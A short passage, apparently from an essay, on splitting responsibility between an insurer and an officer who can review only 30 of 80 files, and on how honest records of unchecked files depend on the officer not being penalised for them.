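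The organisation and the person can both be to blame. The Delaware rule makes both responsible by default, and an employer could divide responsibility according to who had control. An officer with time to check 30 of her 80 files could record which ones she had checked and answer for those, while the insurer answered for the other 50. She would record them honestly only if marking a file "not checked" did her no harm. The insurer would then have a written count of the decisions it had sent out without review.
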